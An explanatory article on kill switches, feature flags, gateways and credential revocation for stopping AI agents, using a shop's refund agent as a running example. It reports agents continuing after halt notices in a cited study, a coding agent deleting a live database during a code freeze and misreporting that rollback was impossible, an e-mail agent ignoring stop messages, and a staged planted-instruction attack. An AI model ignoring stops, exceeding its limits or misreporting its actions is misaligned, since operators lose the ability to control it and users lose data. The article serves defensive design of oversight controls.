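# Kill switches, circuit breakers and feature flags for AI agents

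## What is a kill switch for an AI agent, and where did the idea come from?

A kill switch for an AI agent is a control that lets a person or a program stop the agent, or one of the things it can do, without a new software release. An *agent* is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions by calling outside functions. Companies now let agents send messages, pay refunds, change customer records and deploy code. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it. If an agent starts paying the wrong people, the operator has to stop it before programmers look for the fault. In May 2026, six national cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommended that designers provide for this. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026),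 which the other agencies co-wrote, lists "interruption during task execution" among the points of human control that an agent should have.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a shop runs an agent that answers customers' messages, and a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken. The agent can call three outside functions, known as tools. One looks up orders, one issues refunds through a payment company, and one sends e-mail. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* calls the first kind a data tool and the other two action tools.

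The language model only produces text. A separate program, the *orchestrator*, sends it the customer's message, the shop's instructions and the list of tools. If the model outputs a request for a tool, known as a *tool call*, the orchestrator executes the request and sends the result back to the model, which then produces its next output. Here the model first outputs a call to look up the order, and the orchestrator returns the record. The model then outputs a call to refund $60, which the orchestrator passes to the payment company. The company moves the money and returns a confirmation. Next, the model outputs a call to e-mail the customer about the refund. It then returns a closing message with no tool call, and the loop ends. OpenAI's list of common exits from the loop also includes errors and reaching a maximum number of turns.

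Looking up the order changed nothing outside the agent, but the refund and the e-mail did. Such changes are called *side effects*, and they are the main reason to have a switch. The switch can stop a side effect only up to a certain point. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) places that point where the tool can no longer take the action back by itself, such as when the e-mail is handed over for delivery or a request captures the payment. Until then, the switch can still stop the refund, because it is only text on its way to the payment company.

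| Moment in the loop | How the operator could stop it there | What has changed outside by then |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's message arrives | Refuse it, or send refund requests to staff before the model runs | Nothing |
| The model requests the order record | Decline to run the look-up, or end the loop | Nothing |
| The model requests the refund | Block the call, or hold it until a person approves | Nothing |
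| The payment company has the request | Ask the payment company to cancel, if it still can | Perhaps the money has moved |
| The model requests the e-mail | Block the call | The customer has $60 and no explanation |
| The loop ends | Too late for this customer; the operator can still keep the next loop from starting | The customer has the money and the e-mail |

Besides the orchestrator, a *gateway* can block a call. A gateway is a checkpoint outside the agent that its model calls or tool calls must pass through. The shop might put one between the orchestrator and the payment company. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told IT Brew, for *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, that he likes gateways because staff can watch there for sudden spikes in call rates or repeated permission denials. A *circuit breaker* acts on such a measurement automatically, for example by blocking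 further refunds once the hour's total passes a limit. By contrast, a person can use a kill switch for any reason, including a hunch.

Toolkits for building agents already include checks at several of these points. OpenAI's developer documentation describes checks before the main model runs, around a tool call and before the final output is sent, as well as a pause for human approval before side effects such as cancellations. But according to OpenAI's guide, the toolkit's checks run by default while the agent is already producing output, and a failed check raises an exception, so a quick tool call could in principle finish before the check does. Khan tested six widely used open-source frameworks and found none in which pauses, cancellations and timeouts reliably prevented side effects after the stop.

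### The switch in software

As code, a kill switch can be very small:

```
if flag("refunds_enabled"):
    issue_refund(order, amount)
else:
    hand_to_staff(order)
```

The setting `refunds_enabled` is a *feature flag*, a value that the program reads while it runs and that turns a behaviour on or off, for everyone or for chosen groups. Normally it is true and refunds go out. *Kill Switches*, a manual page from Datadog, which sells monitoring and flag software, defines a kill switch as a true/false flag that is "on" by default. To stop refunds, somebody at the shop opens the flag's page and adds a rule that serves "false" to the affected customers, or to all of them. The running program picks up the new value and stops issuing those refunds, without anyone having to rewrite or reinstall it.

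Datadog presents this as a way to disable features instantly, but according to its instructions, the change takes effect at the next configuration refresh. Any refund that passes the `if` check before then still goes out. The flag also affects only the code that reads it, so if another part of the shop's software can reach the payment company without that check, refunds can continue while the flag's page shows them as off.

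The program also needs a fallback value for when it cannot reach the flag. Datadog advises "true", so that a connection fault does not turn a feature off by accident. A control set this way *fails open*, meaning that actions go through when the program cannot reach it; a control that *fails closed* blocks them. Datadog's advice is sensible for a button on a photo site but much less obviously right for a tool that pays out money, because the outage that makes the switch necessary may also stop the program from reaching it.

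### Three ancestors

The most familiar ancestor is the emergency stop on factory machinery. The international standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action trigger the stop at any time and in any operating mode. The stop overrides all other operations but must not impair protective functions such as the release of trapped people. It stays in effect until someone resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not start the machine. Each stop device has a "span of control", the predetermined section of machinery that it stops. The standard treats the emergency stop as a complement to other safeguards and forbids using it to replace them. Two requirements seem hardest to apply to agents. Stopping must create no additional hazards, which may require a predetermined shutdown sequence, and the person who presses the button must not have to consider what will follow.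 The shop cannot easily promise that for its refund agent, since a stop at the wrong second leaves a customer with money and no explanation.

Firms that trade by algorithm met a problem closer to the shop's, because their programs act at speed on other organisations' systems. In the European Union, they must follow Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, a technical standard under the MiFID II directive on financial markets. In an emergency, a firm must be able to withdraw any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, from any or all of the trading venues it uses. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The EU's securities regulator clarified in ESMA's *Kill functionality*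 (2017) that a firm doesn't need a single button covering every kind of asset. It may combine switches and written procedures, as long as a single decision can withdraw all orders or any subset of them at once. Article 12 covers orders already sent rather than the program that sent them, whereas a feature flag stops new actions and leaves the sent ones alone. For the shop, the equivalent of the trading rule would be the ability to recall every pending refund at the payment company, along with a record of which agent requested each one.

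The kill switch for AI agents descends most directly from the feature flag, which software teams adopted for reasons that had little to do with safety. The photo-sharing site Flickr kept all its code in one line of development and released it several times a day, which was awkward when a new feature took months to build. Flickr's *Flipping Out* describes wrapping the unfinished feature in an if-statement and setting its value separately for each environment, so that the public servers could run the same code with the feature off. The same if-statement can turn the feature off after launch. *Convincing management that cooperation and collaboration was worth it* (2012), a post on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap, recounts that before Flickr released a feature for tagging people in photos, its architect listed every part that might overload the site, how likely the trouble was, how to turn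 that part off and what this would mean for customer care. Hodgson's *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (2017) later put flags for operations staff in their own category, "ops toggles", which includes a small number of long-lived kill switches that let staff turn off less vital parts of a system under strain.

### Why agents strain the inherited designs

Flickr's architect could make that list because programmers had written every path through the feature. In an agent, the model picks the path while the software runs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors note that identical prompts can lead to different actions and that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated. If the shop turns off the refund tool but leaves on a tool that issues gift vouchers, a model instructed to resolve complaints might well send vouchers instead, and the shop would keep losing money.

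Refusals also work differently in agents. When a flag is false in an ordinary program, the program runs the branch a programmer wrote for that case. In an agent, the refusal usually goes back to the model as another result, and the model selects the next action. It may repeat the call or try another way to reach the same end, and the agencies warn that agents may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. OpenAI's guide recommends limiting retries and then handing over to a person. This helps when an agent keeps failing, but not when it gets around the refusal on its second attempt, before reaching the limit.

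Agents can also start other agents. OpenAI's guide treats this as ordinary design and gives the example of a refund agent that another agent can call as a tool. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes systems with deep layers of sub-agents. According to the cyber agencies, operators cannot always see these chains. A stop that halts only the agent at the top may leave the others working. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, responds to the observation that a stop may require intervention on each sub-agent. It proposes revoking the first agent's authority in a way that invalidates every credential derived from it. This should work where the sub-agents use derived credentials, but a sub-agent that holds the shop's permanent key to the payment company would keep working.

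An emergency stop acts on a machine in the factory, but the refund agent's effects take place at the payment company and in the customer's inbox. An opinion article in Gulf News points out that halting an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on this kind of autonomous activity in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the centre advises organisations to make sure they can halt such activity immediately, if necessary by restricting the agent's network access and its communication with the infrastructure that runs the model.

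The factory button also depends on somebody nearby seeing the hazard, whereas agents' processes can outpace human monitoring, as the six agencies point out. Agents also differ from a stamping press in that they can potentially discover weaknesses in the technical controls around them, as the National Cyber Security Centre warns. Most of these warnings are based on reasoning and invented scenarios, with Khan's tests as the main exception, so they are better evidence of how a stop can fail than of how often it does.

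### Two things under one name

Press coverage uses "AI kill switch" for two different controls. The first, like the shop's switch, stops one agent while the model behind it keeps serving the developer's other customers. The second shuts down a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, for everyone who uses it. IT Brew's article begins with the first, turning a misbehaving agent off and on again, but within a few lines it is discussing the second. It cites the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would require large developers to be able to stop inference (the running of a model to produce output) and shut down AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop.

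Neither control can replace the other. Shutting down the model would halt the refund agent, unless the shop had set its orchestrator to fall back on another company's model. It would also halt every other business's agents that depend on the same model, and it would not recover refunds already paid. Copies of the model might also keep running because, as Gulf News observes, a provider's control over its own service does not automatically extend to versions that others operate independently. Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is close to impossible to build today and likened it to shutting down the internet globally. He advised IT teams to control their own agents and keep outside agents out of their systems.

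## How much should be switched off: the agent, a tool, an intent or a customer segment?

Suppose the shop's agent has started paying refunds on orders that arrived intact. Staff could turn off every agent the company runs, only this agent, only its refund tool, or only the version of its instructions that went live that morning. In each case the software checks the details of the agent's next action against a condition and blocks the action if they match. The choices differ in how much useful work they let continue and in which harmful actions they fail to block.

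| What staff turn off | What the switch matches on | What keeps running | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | Any call from a registered agent | Staff and ordinary software | An agent that somebody set up without connecting it to the switch |
| One agent | The agent's identifier | The company's other agents | A second copy under another name, or another agent with the same fault |
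| One running session and its sub-agents | The identifier of the session that began the work | Every other conversation | A sub-agent without that identifier; the same fault in the next conversation |
| One tool | The tool's name | The conversation and the other tools | Another tool with the same effect, such as gift vouchers |
| One intent, or kind of request | The label that a classifier gives the customer's message | All other kinds of request | Messages with the wrong label |
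| One customer segment | Account type, region or another customer attribute | Service for everyone else | Customers whose recorded segment is out of date |
| One model or prompt version | The version in use for that call | The whole service, on another version | A fault that lies in a tool or in the data |

Sub-agents make the third row harder to get right. In the conference talk *Agents Need Feature Flags*, backend engineer Gupta (2026) describes a parent agent that sends all its own calls through the flag check but starts a child that calls the model and the tools directly, so the switch doesn't affect the child. Gupta calls this the biggest failure he sees. To avoid it, the orchestrator has to pass the first session's identifier to every sub-agent and send all their calls through the same check.

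Turning off a version is the least disruptive option when a new version caused the trouble. In Gupta's example, customers in a trial group get version 3 of the prompt (the agent's standing instructions), paying customers get version 2 and everyone else gets version 1. If version 3 causes problems, staff can move the trial group back to version 1, and nobody loses the agent. However, a gateway that stores responses to save money can keep returning version 3's answers after the change.

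Switching off a tool stops the agent from using it, but the agent can still make false statements or promises in the chat. Gupta showed a storyboard in which staff turn off the e-mail tool during a conversation and the agent then offers to draft the message for the customer to copy. The scene was based on a real support bot that had told users about a nonexistent policy. The conference's written version, AI Engineer's *Agents Need Feature Flags* (2026), points out that revoking permission to send e-mail does not settle whether a policy statement is true. The shop's agent could keep promising refunds after staff had turned off the refund tool, and the shop would have to honour those promises or disappoint the customers.

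### How the program evaluates a flag

A switch can match on the tool or the customer only if the program supplies those facts each time it reads the flag. In flag software, these facts are called the *evaluation context*. The context in FeatBit's *Feature Flags for AI Agents*, a guide from a company that makes flag software, includes the user, account, agent, session, region, account tier, workflow and the tool's risk level. If the program leaves out the region, the flag can't be used to turn the agent off in just one region.

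For the shop, the check immediately before the refund could look like this:

```
context = {
    "agent":   "shop-support",
    "session": first_session_id,
    "tool":    "issue_refund",
    "intent":  current_intent(conversation),
    "segment": current_segment(customer),
    "region":  customer.region,
    "version": prompt_version
}

blocked = is_off("all_agents")
for name, value in context:
    if is_off(name, value):
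        blocked = True

if blocked:
    result = "Refunds are unavailable. Hand over to staff."
else:
    result = issue_refund(order, amount)
```

Any switch that is off blocks the refund, even if all the others are on. The order of the checks therefore doesn't affect the result.

Rule order matters in flag services that check a list of rules from the top and return the value of the first match. Suppose the shop launched refunds to business customers first, and the rule that turns refunds on for them is still at the top of the list. If someone sets the default at the bottom to "off" in an emergency, business customers still match the top rule and the agent keeps paying them refunds, which are probably larger than other customers' refunds. A global "off" has to override every narrower "on" because the person using it may not know which exceptions colleagues have added, or have time to find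 out.

FeatBit's sample code handles this by keeping the broad switch in its own flag, `agent-enabled`. The code reads that flag first and, if it is false, returns the mode "off" without reading any narrower flag. But the code also passes the customer's context to `agent-enabled`, so staff could add exceptions to a flag meant to be global and recreate the same problem. When the agent is off, the sample also returns an empty list of forbidden tools, so an orchestrator that checked only that list, and not the `enabled` value, would let every tool run.

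When the program reads a flag matters as much as the order. Gupta reports faults from several teams, including a flag that the program reads only once, at the start of a session, so that using the switch doesn't affect conversations already under way. He also warns that a customer's segment at the first message may be stale by the twentieth, and recommends logging it. A log lets staff work out afterwards why the switch missed a customer, but only a fresh look-up before the call, as in the code above, prevents the miss. FeatBit adds that telling the model which mode it is in does not count as enforcement, and that the server has to apply the decision before the side effect.

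### Why an intent switch leaks

A tool has an exact name, and the check either finds it or doesn't. An intent switch instead depends on a classifier, a program that sorts each message into a kind of request, and classifiers make mistakes. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 conversations a day, 4% of them about refunds, and staff turn off the refund intent so that those customers go to a person. The classifier recognises 95% of refund requests:

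```
10,000 × 0.04 = 400   refund requests a day
   400 × 0.95 = 380   go to staff
   400 − 380  =  20   still reach the agent
```

If the agent wrongly paid $60 on each of those 20, the shop would lose $1,200 a day even with its refund switch off. A classifier that caught 99% would still let four through. Turning off the refund tool stops all refunds, however customers phrase their requests, provided that every route to the payment company passes through the check.

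The classifier could easily miss more refund requests than this, since the 95% figure describes ordinary traffic. Customers who discover that the word "refund" puts them in a queue may ask the agent to "make this right" instead. A classifier that runs only on the first message would also miss a conversation that begins with a question about delivery and turns into a refund request at the fifth message. If the classifier also mislabels 1% of the other 9,600 conversations as refund requests, 96 customers a day with unrelated questions end up in the refund queue.

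The intent switch is still useful because it sends customers to staff, which the tool switch does not do. If the shop turns off only the refund tool, all 400 customers talk to an agent that cannot help them and may offer vouchers or promise money. Turning off only the intent still lets 20 of them get a refund from the agent. Turning off both sends 380 customers straight to staff and leaves the other 20 with an agent that cannot issue refunds. The shop would want to turn off vouchers as well, since the agent could still offer them to those 20.

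### Stopping before the cause is known

Switching off one part of an agent keeps the rest of the service running, but it only fixes the fault if staff have identified the right part. For example, if the order look-up starts returning other customers' records, the agent may issue wrong refunds even though the refund tool works perfectly. The accounts department notices the refunds, and staff turn off the refund tool. The wrong refunds stop and the problem looks fixed, but the agent keeps e-mailing people about strangers' orders. Turning off the whole agent would have stopped both problems, even before anyone knew the cause.

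A full stop mostly interrupts conversations that had nothing wrong with them when the narrow diagnosis was right. If the 10,000 conversations arrive evenly through the day, the agent handles about 417 an hour, of which 17 concern refunds. Stopping it for an hour prevents at most 17 wrong refunds, worth about $1,000, and sends 400 other customers to staff. At five minutes each, those customers would keep 33 people busy for the hour, and the shop presumably bought the agent to avoid that staffing. Staff may also hesitate to use a switch this disruptive. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* quotes JetStream's chief executive, Raj Rajamani, as saying that one of the main reasons firms hold back on AI is that they cannot stop one system without affecting others. He was announcing a product that stops systems individually, but the hesitation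 he describes is plausible.

The choice depends on how sure staff are of the cause and how much damage a wrong guess would do in an hour. For $60 refunds and a fault that staff can reproduce, the tool switch seems better. If the agent can delete records or write to every customer at once, a wrong guess could do far more harm than an hour of queues, so staff should stop everything the fault might reach, then restore it part by part. This is also a good reason to follow Gupta's advice to build one switch for the whole agent and one for each tool before any other control. The agent switch works when nobody knows the cause, and the tool switches let staff restore the service in stages.

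FeatBit describes stages for launching an agent that would also work for restoring one. The agent first proposes actions without executing them, then works for employees or test accounts, then for a small group of customers, and then for progressively more. The shop might bring back order look-ups first, then e-mail, and refunds last. Each step also tests the part it restores, so if strangers' orders reappear as soon as look-ups return, staff know that the look-ups are faulty.

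Restoring an agent in parts limits service and also slows learning about the fault, because a stopped agent produces no new evidence and a barely restored one produces very little. Suppose the fault affects one refund in 200, and the shop restores refunds for 5% of requests, the share Gupta suggests for the first trial of a new prompt. If the agent then handles 20 refunds a day, the shop would wait ten days on average to see the fault once, and would need about 600 refunds, or 30 days, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For rare faults, a first week without a failure is therefore weak evidence of a fix, and staff learn more by replaying the logged conversations that went wrong.

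### What the products offer

Much of this assumes that the operator can choose how much to stop, which some products do not appear to allow. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had published about 30 widely used agents by 31 December 2025. It lists a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them, but none for four others, even though they act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. It also reports that some unnamed enterprise platforms only let the operator stop all agents or withdraw the deployment. On such a platform, the shop could not stop its refund agent without also stopping the one that answers questions about opening hours.

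These counts measure documentation, so they may miss stops that exist and include stops that don't work. Staufer and colleagues tried demonstrations where they could but ran no experiments on how the agents behave, and developers sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 draft entries.

The Index's website also shows how little "documented" can mean. AI Agent Index's *Copilot Agents*, the entry on Microsoft's platform, says that the user can pause or stop the agent at any time. The entries for *Glean Agents*, *Zapier Agents*, Google's *Gemini Enterprise* and OpenAI's *Agent Builder* contain the same sentence. It doesn't specify whether "the user" is a customer closing one conversation or an operator stopping every conversation at once, and the shop needs the second. For Salesforce, AI Agent Index's *Agentforce* lists only that the user can decline to approve actions, which can't stop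 an action that never needed approval. In AI Agent Index's *AI Agents*, on ServiceNow, the field for emergency stops repeats the text on monitoring, so it doesn't show whether an emergency stop exists.

The evidence on the missing stops is somewhat firmer. AI Agent Index's *watsonx Orchestrate* records no apparent option to stop IBM's agent once it is running. IBM may have added one since. Its *Agentic Control Plane* advertises central control of all of a company's agents, with policy enforcement, but that need not include a way to stop one run. Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by a security vendor, finds that HubSpot's background agents have no way to stop a single running instance.

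A product without an obvious stop button may still have settings that can serve as one. The Agentforce entry describes restricting topics and actions until a customer has verified their identity, and Salesforce's *The Enterprise AI Agent Era* claims that variables and filters let builders control which actions an agent can take in a given context. An operator could presumably use the same settings to switch off the refund topic and the refund action, if somebody set them up before the emergency. Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (2025) describes a finer check, in which Microsoft's Copilot Studio sends an agent's planned tools and actions to an outside monitoring system before execution. Microsoft claims that if the monitor detects a threat, it stops the agent immediately and notifies the user. Nobody has to choose a tool or a segment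 to switch off, but the check works only on threats that the monitor recognises.

Vendors have made larger claims since the Index closed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*, reports ServiceNow's claim that its AI Control Tower can pause, redirect or stop any agent in the enterprise in a single action. In a simulated attack on stage, a planted instruction told an agent to set shipping to $1, and the company's president, Amit Zavery, pressed one button to revoke the agent's permissions. The demonstration covered only one agent, so it does not show that the product can stop any agent in the enterprise. That claim also depends on another ServiceNow claim, that the product finds and catalogues every agent automatically, because the switch cannot stop an agent missing from the catalogue.

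JetStream, Rajamani's company, has the opposite emphasis. It sells a switch that shuts down one agent while the rest keep working. According to the announcement, the switch revokes that agent's access rights, staff can reverse the action, and a timestamped record shows who did what. JetStream says the switch can target one agent because each agent has its own access rights, which many companies will have to set up first. If the shop's refund and delivery agents share a key to the payment company, staff can't revoke the refund agent's access without also stopping the delivery agent from making payments. The announcement reports no independent test.

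## Where must the switch sit to stop the agent?

The shop could stop the refund agent by revoking its access rights, as JetStream's switch does. Staff could also write "stop issuing refunds" into the agent's instructions, have the orchestrator refuse the call, block it at a gateway or shut down the computer that runs the agent. These options differ mainly in how much they depend on the agent. An instruction works only if the model follows it. A check in the orchestrator works whatever the model outputs, but only on actions that pass through the orchestrator. A gateway can also block calls that bypass the orchestrator's check. Killing the process or cutting the network works even on an agent whose code nobody at the shop understands, though it usually stops other things as well.

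| Layer | What it stops | What gets past it | How soon it acts | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Whatever the model then leaves undone | A model that carries on with its task; an instruction lost from a long conversation | The next time the model runs, if the model complies | Very little |
| Check in the orchestrator | The next tool call, or the whole loop | Sub-agents, scripts and scheduled jobs outside the loop | Before the next call, if the orchestrator reads the setting each time | Conversations in that loop |
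| Block at the gateway | Every matching call that arrives there | Direct connections, and keys that the agent holds itself | At the next call | Other software on the same route |
| Infrastructure: killing the process | The loop and everything else in that process | Automatic restarts, copies on other machines, requests already sent | Usually within seconds | All conversations in the process, and any unsaved record of their progress |
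| Infrastructure: revoking credentials | Access to services that check those credentials | Tokens already issued, and other keys | At once, or when the last token expires | Other software with the same credentials |
| Infrastructure: cutting the network | Traffic to the tools, the model or both | Actions on the local machine, and routes that the block misses | Usually within seconds | Everything else on that connection, perhaps including logs and remote access for staff |

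### Asking the agent to stop

Telling an agent to stop needs no engineering, so most people would probably try it first. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026), a single-author study, measured how often this works. The agent had to check the health of a live server with read-only commands, then summarise its disk use, memory, load and busiest processes. After the first or second command, the test program delivered a notice that the operation had been halted and that an AI agent should issue no further commands. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in 20 runs and as a message in the conversation in another 20. Half of the runs used OpenAI's GPT-4o and half used the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

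None of the 40 runs stopped. The agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the health check. No agent mentioned the notice in its final message when it appeared in the command output, but all 20 acknowledged it when it appeared in the conversation, typically after finishing the work. A clearer or more prominent notice would therefore not have been enough to stop these two models.

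Munirathinam concedes that the agents may have been finishing a short task rather than ignoring the notice. The difference hardly matters for a disk check, but the shop's agent could pay two more refunds after the order to stop if it finished its task the same way.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs on the same set-up when the notice was in the command output, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Even 80% would be poor for an emergency control, and with so few runs, Gemini's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The results are weak evidence of how current models would respond, because all three models are old. OpenAI released its two in 2024, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025. But the results show that obedience to a stop can vary enormously between models, so an operator who changes models cannot assume that a stop instruction still works.

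Notices worked better before the agent had started. Munirathinam also tested a login notice that prohibited automated access, and four models withdrew in 66 of 80 runs. But the wording of the prompt could override the notice. In a smaller test, GPT-4o withdrew in all five runs when its prompt contained only the task, but went ahead in four of five when the prompt added that the owner had authorised the check. Going ahead was arguably correct if the owner really had authorised it. This is still a problem for a kill switch, because the stop and the authorisation are both text, and which one prevails depends on the model.

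Two public cases show the same weakness outside a test. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. According to the account he posted as it happened, the agent then wrongly told him that he could not roll back the deletion. He tried the rollback himself and recovered the data.

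Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and that it was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. He also said that existing backups could restore a project with one click. The separation seems the most important remedy, because an agent that can reach only a development database cannot delete the live one, even if it ignores its instructions.

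In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her own computer. She had asked it to suggest which e-mails to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval before doing anything. This had worked on a small test inbox. By her account, her real inbox was so large that the software compressed the earlier conversation into a summary, which omitted the instruction to wait. The agent started deleting e-mails. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it kept deleting until she ran to the computer and ended its processes there.

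Yue's standing instruction and her messages may have failed for different reasons. The instruction disappeared from the text the model received. A typed "stop" can fail even if no text is lost, because an orchestrator may hold new messages until the current series of tool calls finishes. A stop button in a chat window has the same fault if it only sends the model a message.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agentic AI on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the centre advises operators to consider whether an agent could lose important constraints when the software compresses its context, and to repeat critical instructions if necessary. The centre adds, "do not rely on prompting alone". Repetition might have kept Yue's instruction in the agent's context,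 but it would not have helped with the models that acknowledged the notice and carried on.

### Ending the loop

The orchestrator can stop the agent without asking the model anything. In simplified form, its loop with a stop check looks like this:

```
while not stopped(agent, session):
    output = call_model(conversation)
    conversation.add(output)
    if output has no tool calls:
        return output.text
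    for call in output.tool_calls:
        if stopped(agent, session):
            return "Stopped by the operator."
        conversation.add(execute(call))
return "Stopped by the operator."
```

The function `stopped` reads a flag that staff control. The check is inside the `for` loop because a model can request several tool calls in one output. If the orchestrator read the flag only once per output, ten more e-mails from the same batch could go out after staff used the switch.

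This code ends the loop, so the orchestrator requests no more output from the model and this run of the agent can take no further action. Refusing a tool call is weaker because the model can still call another tool.

Munirathinam tested a stop of this kind on a simulated task with six models. The program that ran the loop searched every tool result for the halt notice and ended the loop as soon as it found one. All 120 runs stopped with no further tool calls. In another 120 runs, the agents received the same notice but nothing enforced it, and only 28 stopped. Gemini accounted for 20 of those, and the other five models stopped in 8 of 100 runs. Agents in the unenforced runs took 195 further actions in total. None of the 60 runs without a notice stopped by mistake.

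The 120 out of 120 result was guaranteed by the design, as the study acknowledges, because a loop that has ended cannot make another call. It shows that the code worked with six models, but it doesn't show that stops at real companies always succeed. The 28 out of 120 result is more informative, although most of these models are older too. One exception is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which was among the five models that rarely or never stopped when asked.

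In the study, the server that the agent was working on issued the stop, so it made sense to search tool results for the notice. The shop should be wary of copying this. If a customer could write the notice into an order's comment field, the agent's loop would end when it looked up that order, and anyone who learned the wording could block the agent this way. Munirathinam raises a similar concern about malicious servers. A flag that only staff can change avoids this problem.

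The flag has its own delay, though. If the orchestrator fetches the flag every 30 seconds and the agent makes 30 tool calls a minute, up to 15 calls could go through after someone uses the switch. If the orchestrator waits for a slow tool to finish, it won't read the flag until then, and a call already under way may still take effect after the stop.

Actions that never pass through the loop are a more serious problem. An agent that can run commands may have started a background script or scheduled a job for midnight, and both can still run after the loop stops. Sub-agents that call their tools directly also bypass the check. If the agent has permission to change files on the orchestrator's own computer, it might even alter the check, perhaps by accident while fixing something else. The shop's refund agent has three fixed tools and can do none of this, so a check in the orchestrator covers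 most of what could go wrong with it. The check covers much less for a coding agent with command-line access.

### Blocking calls on the way out

A gateway catches some of these calls because it sits in front of the service that carries out the action. For a refund, the orchestrator sends the gateway the request and the agent's identity. The gateway passes the request to the payment company only if staff haven't blocked that agent or tool. The midnight job's refund would have to take the same route, so the same block would stop it.

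A switch at the gateway works only if the agent has no other route to the payment company. If the company's key is stored on the agent's computer, a script there can contact the company directly, bypassing the gateway. Turner describes two measures in the NCSC's advice that close this gap. The operator can have a proxy, a program that forwards requests, add the credentials so that the agent never holds them. The operator can also deny all network connections by default and permit only the ones the agent needs. If the shop permits only the connection to the gateway, and only the gateway has the payment key, a script can neither reach the payment company directly nor authenticate itself.

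The gateway must also tell the agents apart, and the NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from those of people and other systems. If employees' refunds reached the gateway under the agent's identity, blocking the agent would also stop employees from issuing refunds, just as its customers started coming to them.

The centre also advises making it as easy as possible for third parties to identify where an agent's activity comes from, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. The payment company may well notice a surge in refunds before the shop does, and a warning that names the agent lets the shop's staff block it at once.

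A gateway usually receives a request without the conversation that led to it, so it can't distinguish a $60 refund for a broken kettle from a $60 refund for an intact one. This makes it a good place to block a tool or an agent, but a poor place to block an intent unless the orchestrator sends an intent label with the request. Even then, a wrong label can cause the gateway to block a valid request or let through one it should have blocked.

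### Killing the process and revoking its credentials

Yue ended the deletions by killing the processes, which works because the operating system can end a process regardless of what the model outputs. This is usually final on a laptop, but businesses commonly run their server software under a supervising program that restarts anything that crashes, and it may treat a killed agent as a crashed one. Staff then have to set the supervisor to run zero copies of the agent, or it will start again within seconds. A single process may also serve hundreds of conversations. Killing it ends all of them and can erase the only record of which steps each had completed.

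Staff must also know where the process is running. SC Media's *CrowdStrike unveils Falcon Guardian to secure AI agents* describes a 2026 product from CrowdStrike, a security company. Its sensor lists known and unapproved agents on employees' Windows and macOS computers, and the product disables the unapproved ones. It would suit a case like Yue's if her employer owned the computer, but it seems less useful for a refund agent on a rented Linux server.

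Staff can revoke an agent's credentials without finding its process. An agent typically proves that it has permission by sending a *token*, a piece of data issued by an identity service, with each request. Each token expires after a set time, and the agent's software then requests a new one. Staff can block new tokens, invalidate those already issued, or do both. Many people would assume that a kill switch does both.

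The kill switch from Okta, a large seller of identity software, only stops an agent from obtaining new tokens. An administrator has to disable three things by hand: the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server, which issues the tokens. Tokens already issued remain valid until they expire, unless the administrator also revokes them. Disabling the authorization server would presumably also cut off any other software that gets its tokens there.

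The remaining tokens can allow a lot of activity. Suppose each token lasts 60 minutes and the agent makes 30 tool calls a minute, which is roughly what the shop's 10,000 daily conversations would require at four calls each:

```
60 minutes × 30 calls = 1,800 calls   token issued just before the switch
30 minutes × 30 calls =   900 calls   average, if the timing is random
 5 minutes × 30 calls =   150 calls   at most, with five-minute tokens
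```

In ordinary traffic, most of the 1,800 calls would be order look-ups and e-mails, and only about 17 would be refunds. But an agent stuck repeating a $60 refund could in theory pay out $108,000 in that hour, even though its kill switch was already on.

Explicitly revoking a token shortens the hour only if the service receiving it checks for revocation. Some services check every token with the issuer and will reject a revoked one at the next call. Others check only the issuer's signature and the expiry time, without contacting the issuer, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. The shop has to find out which check each of its agent's services uses. It also has to list the credentials that Okta didn't issue. Staff can cancel a permanent key from the payment company, for example, only through that company.

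Short token lifetimes limit the damage in either case, and Turner reports that the NCSC advises using the shortest viable lifetime. However, with five-minute tokens, an outage at the identity service would halt every agent within five minutes, including those working properly.

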